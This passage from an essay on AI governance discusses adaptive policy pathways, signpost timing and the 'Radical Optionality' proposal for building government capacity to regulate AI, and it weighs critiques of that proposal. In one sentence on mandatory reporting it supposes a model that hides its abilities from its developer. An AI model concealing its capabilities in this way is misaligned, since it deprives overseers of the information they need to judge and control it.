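Public warnings can create a similar conflict. A campaign that tells voters AI will transform the world by 2028 might win quick action, but Ord worries that people who make such claims will lose credibility if the transformation hasn't happened by then. That would make it harder for them to influence policy in 2035.

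### Plans that change course

A portfolio funds measures for every scenario at once. An adaptive plan starts with a step that makes sense now and prepares later steps, which planners take only if the evidence supports them. One method, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, came from Dutch water management. Planners estimate the conditions under which each measure will stop being good enough, then map the measures they could switch to at that point. They favour a first step that keeps good options open, and they choose signposts, which are indicators that a switch is near.

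The coastal town could start with its warning system and build the sea wall only if storm surges become more frequent. This would spare it the wall's cost and harm if the threat turned out to be cloudbursts. But the plan works only if

warning time ≥ time to decide + time to act

If the council needs two years to approve the wall and builders need eight years to finish it, the signpost has to appear ten years before the wall is needed. Buying the land and agreeing the design in advance might reduce that to seven.

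The government testing body needs three years to hire its staff. If ministers also need six months to approve an expansion, the signal must come three and a half years before the extra testers are needed. A reserve of vetted experts who could start within a year would cut the required notice to 18 months, so a later signal would still leave enough time to expand.

Early signposts also produce more false alarms. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a dangerous jump in AI ability is coming, and an early signpost appears in 90% of dangerous cases and 30% of safe ones. When it appears, the chance of danger rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%. A later signpost that appears in 90% of dangerous cases and 5% of safe ones raises the chance to about 82%, but leaves less time to act. A sensible plan would take cheap steps, such as calling up the reserve, at the early signpost and save expensive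 ones for the later signpost if there is time to wait for it.

### Radical optionality

The Institute for Law & AI has proposed a strategy of this kind for governments. In Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, the advice is to avoid restrictive regulation for now while quickly building the ability to regulate well later. The argument rests on four assumptions:

- Transformative AI could arrive within ten years.
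- Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to manage it.
- A technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight.
- Building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

The strategy is "radical" because its proponents think governments should be willing to spend "an extraordinary amount of money, effort, and political capital" to keep their options open (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 456*).

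| Proposal | What it would make easier later |
|---|---|
| Companies publish some information and report sensitive details to government; auditors check it | Writing rules that fit the actual risks |
| Stronger protection for whistleblowers | Learning of dangers that break no law |
| Secure channels between agencies and with allies | Responding together at short notice |
| Conditional rules, and definitions that agencies can update | Applying rules only when and where they are needed |
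| More government and independent testing, with a permanent, better-funded CAISI | Judging how dangerous a model is |
| Security standards for model weights and research secrets | Keeping control of a model before release |
| Better pay and faster hiring, perhaps with a reserve of private experts | Expanding quickly in an emergency |
| No broad federal ban on state AI laws before federal rules exist | Learning from the states and using their laws |

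The last proposal responds to a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the US Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in 2025. Winter and Bullock argue that the moratorium would have closed off many options at once, because Congress would have been unlikely to reverse it or replace the state laws soon.

#### Whether the signal comes in time

Waiting makes sense only if officials learn of a danger while they can still respond. Ord expects the uncertainty about timelines to last until the events happen, when only the bluntest responses will be left. Winter and Bullock describe how badly institutions handle exponential growth. Their example is the International Energy Agency, which for more than a decade repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year. Winter and Bullock use this example to argue for preparing early,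 but it also suggests that a well-prepared government could misread the warning signs.

Suppose officials choose a signpost that is triggered when a model reaches one-eighth of a dangerous level of some ability. Three doublings then remain. If the ability doubles every six months, officials have 18 months to act, but if it doubles every three months, they have nine. A signpost that gave enough time when officials chose it may give too little a year later if the ability has started doubling faster.

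Mandatory reporting would help because companies see the results of unreleased models before anyone else does, though it would help much less with a model that hides its abilities from its developer. Even specialists who follow AI full time can miss a change of pace, as the AI Futures Project did before METR's report.

#### Whether anyone acts

A reader of Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, wrote that deciding when to use the option is harder than creating it. The proposals give officials information and staff, but most give them little power to stop a company. Getting that power in an emergency might require a new law, and Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills from Congress became law in 2023.

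Better testing could show that a government needs to slow AI development, but it would not give the government the legal power to do so or a way to check that rivals had slowed down too. This gap matters to people who want to keep the option of slowing down. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill apparently wrote that having this option in future would be "extremely valuable".

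Conditional rules come closest to filling the gap, because legislators can pass them before an emergency and they take effect when a specified event occurs. As with the EU's compute threshold, it is hard to choose an event that remains meaningful. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model, though its total costs were higher.

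Winter and Bullock would let agencies update such definitions. Critics could object that this moves important decisions away from elected legislators. Winter and Bullock accept that flexibility and democratic legitimacy often conflict, but they reply that legislators can limit and supervise the agencies, and that an unprepared government is more likely to end up with something less democratic, such as a secret crash programme to build AI.

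Agencies can also lose the independence they need. According to another reader of Bullock, a Supreme Court ruling of June 2026 lets the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The reader argued that this makes it hard to build an expert staff. It could also make officials slow to report a danger the president would prefer to ignore.

Some people would rely mostly on private governance, in which companies or independent bodies set standards and check compliance. Winter and Bullock support a large role for it, but argue that a competent public office would still have to supervise the private regulators, and that a voluntary group cannot force a company to keep following its rules. Anthropic weakened its pause pledge, which supports their point about voluntary commitments.

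#### Whether the option is cheap to hold

The direct burden on companies could be small. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months. LawAI's announcement, *Radical Optionality* (2026), accepts that some safety measures slow innovation but expects its own to do so only negligibly.

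Winter and Bullock are less careful about public money. In a draft of their essay, they claimed that a measure with a 95% chance of wasting its funding would still be justified many times over, because a 5% chance of helping with such an important transition is worth so much. The same reasoning would justify almost any rival measure, so it doesn't help a government choose which ones to fund. It also fails if the measure has a similar chance of doing as much harm as good.

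Critics most fear abuse of power. Clark, who works at Anthropic and supports all the recommendations, warns that a motivated government can use an authority far more forcefully than its drafters imagined. Bullock admits he can't promise this won't happen. Because of this risk, he and Winter left wider emergency powers out of their proposals. They cite a dispute in which, in their view, the US Department of War used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation.

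Their main safeguard is supervision by Congress and the White House. They also suggest limiting governments to AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders. White House supervision offers little protection against abuse by the White House itself, so the safeguard depends mostly on Congress and the courts.

#### Waiting compared with acting now

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI will need strict rules. Imposing them now is worth 100 points if it does and −20 if it doesn't, so the expected value is 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20 = 16. Keeping the option open costs 6 points, including the expected harm from abuse. If x is the chance that, when strict rules are needed, the signal comes in time and the government acts on it, waiting is worth

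0.3 × 100 × x − 6

If the signal is certain to come in time and the government is certain to act on it (x = 1), waiting is worth 24 points, which is more than acting now. If the signal has a 60% chance of coming in time and the government then has a 50% chance of acting, x is 0.3 and waiting is worth only 3 points. The two policies are worth the same when x is about 73%.

Winter and Bullock would reply that the calculation overstates the value of early rules, because governments are bad at predicting technology. They cite a 1992 American law on home taping, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. If rules written now would achieve only half as much in the dangerous case, acting now is worth 0.3 × 50 − 14 = 1 point, and waiting is better even when x is 0.3.

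They also argue that people who want strict rules immediately should support these proposals anyway, because the proposals are more likely to become law. This is reasonable for most of the proposals, since a licensing system or a moratorium would need the same testers, reports and secure channels. But the argument gives those people no reason to hold back from stricter rules in the meantime, which is the other half of the strategy.
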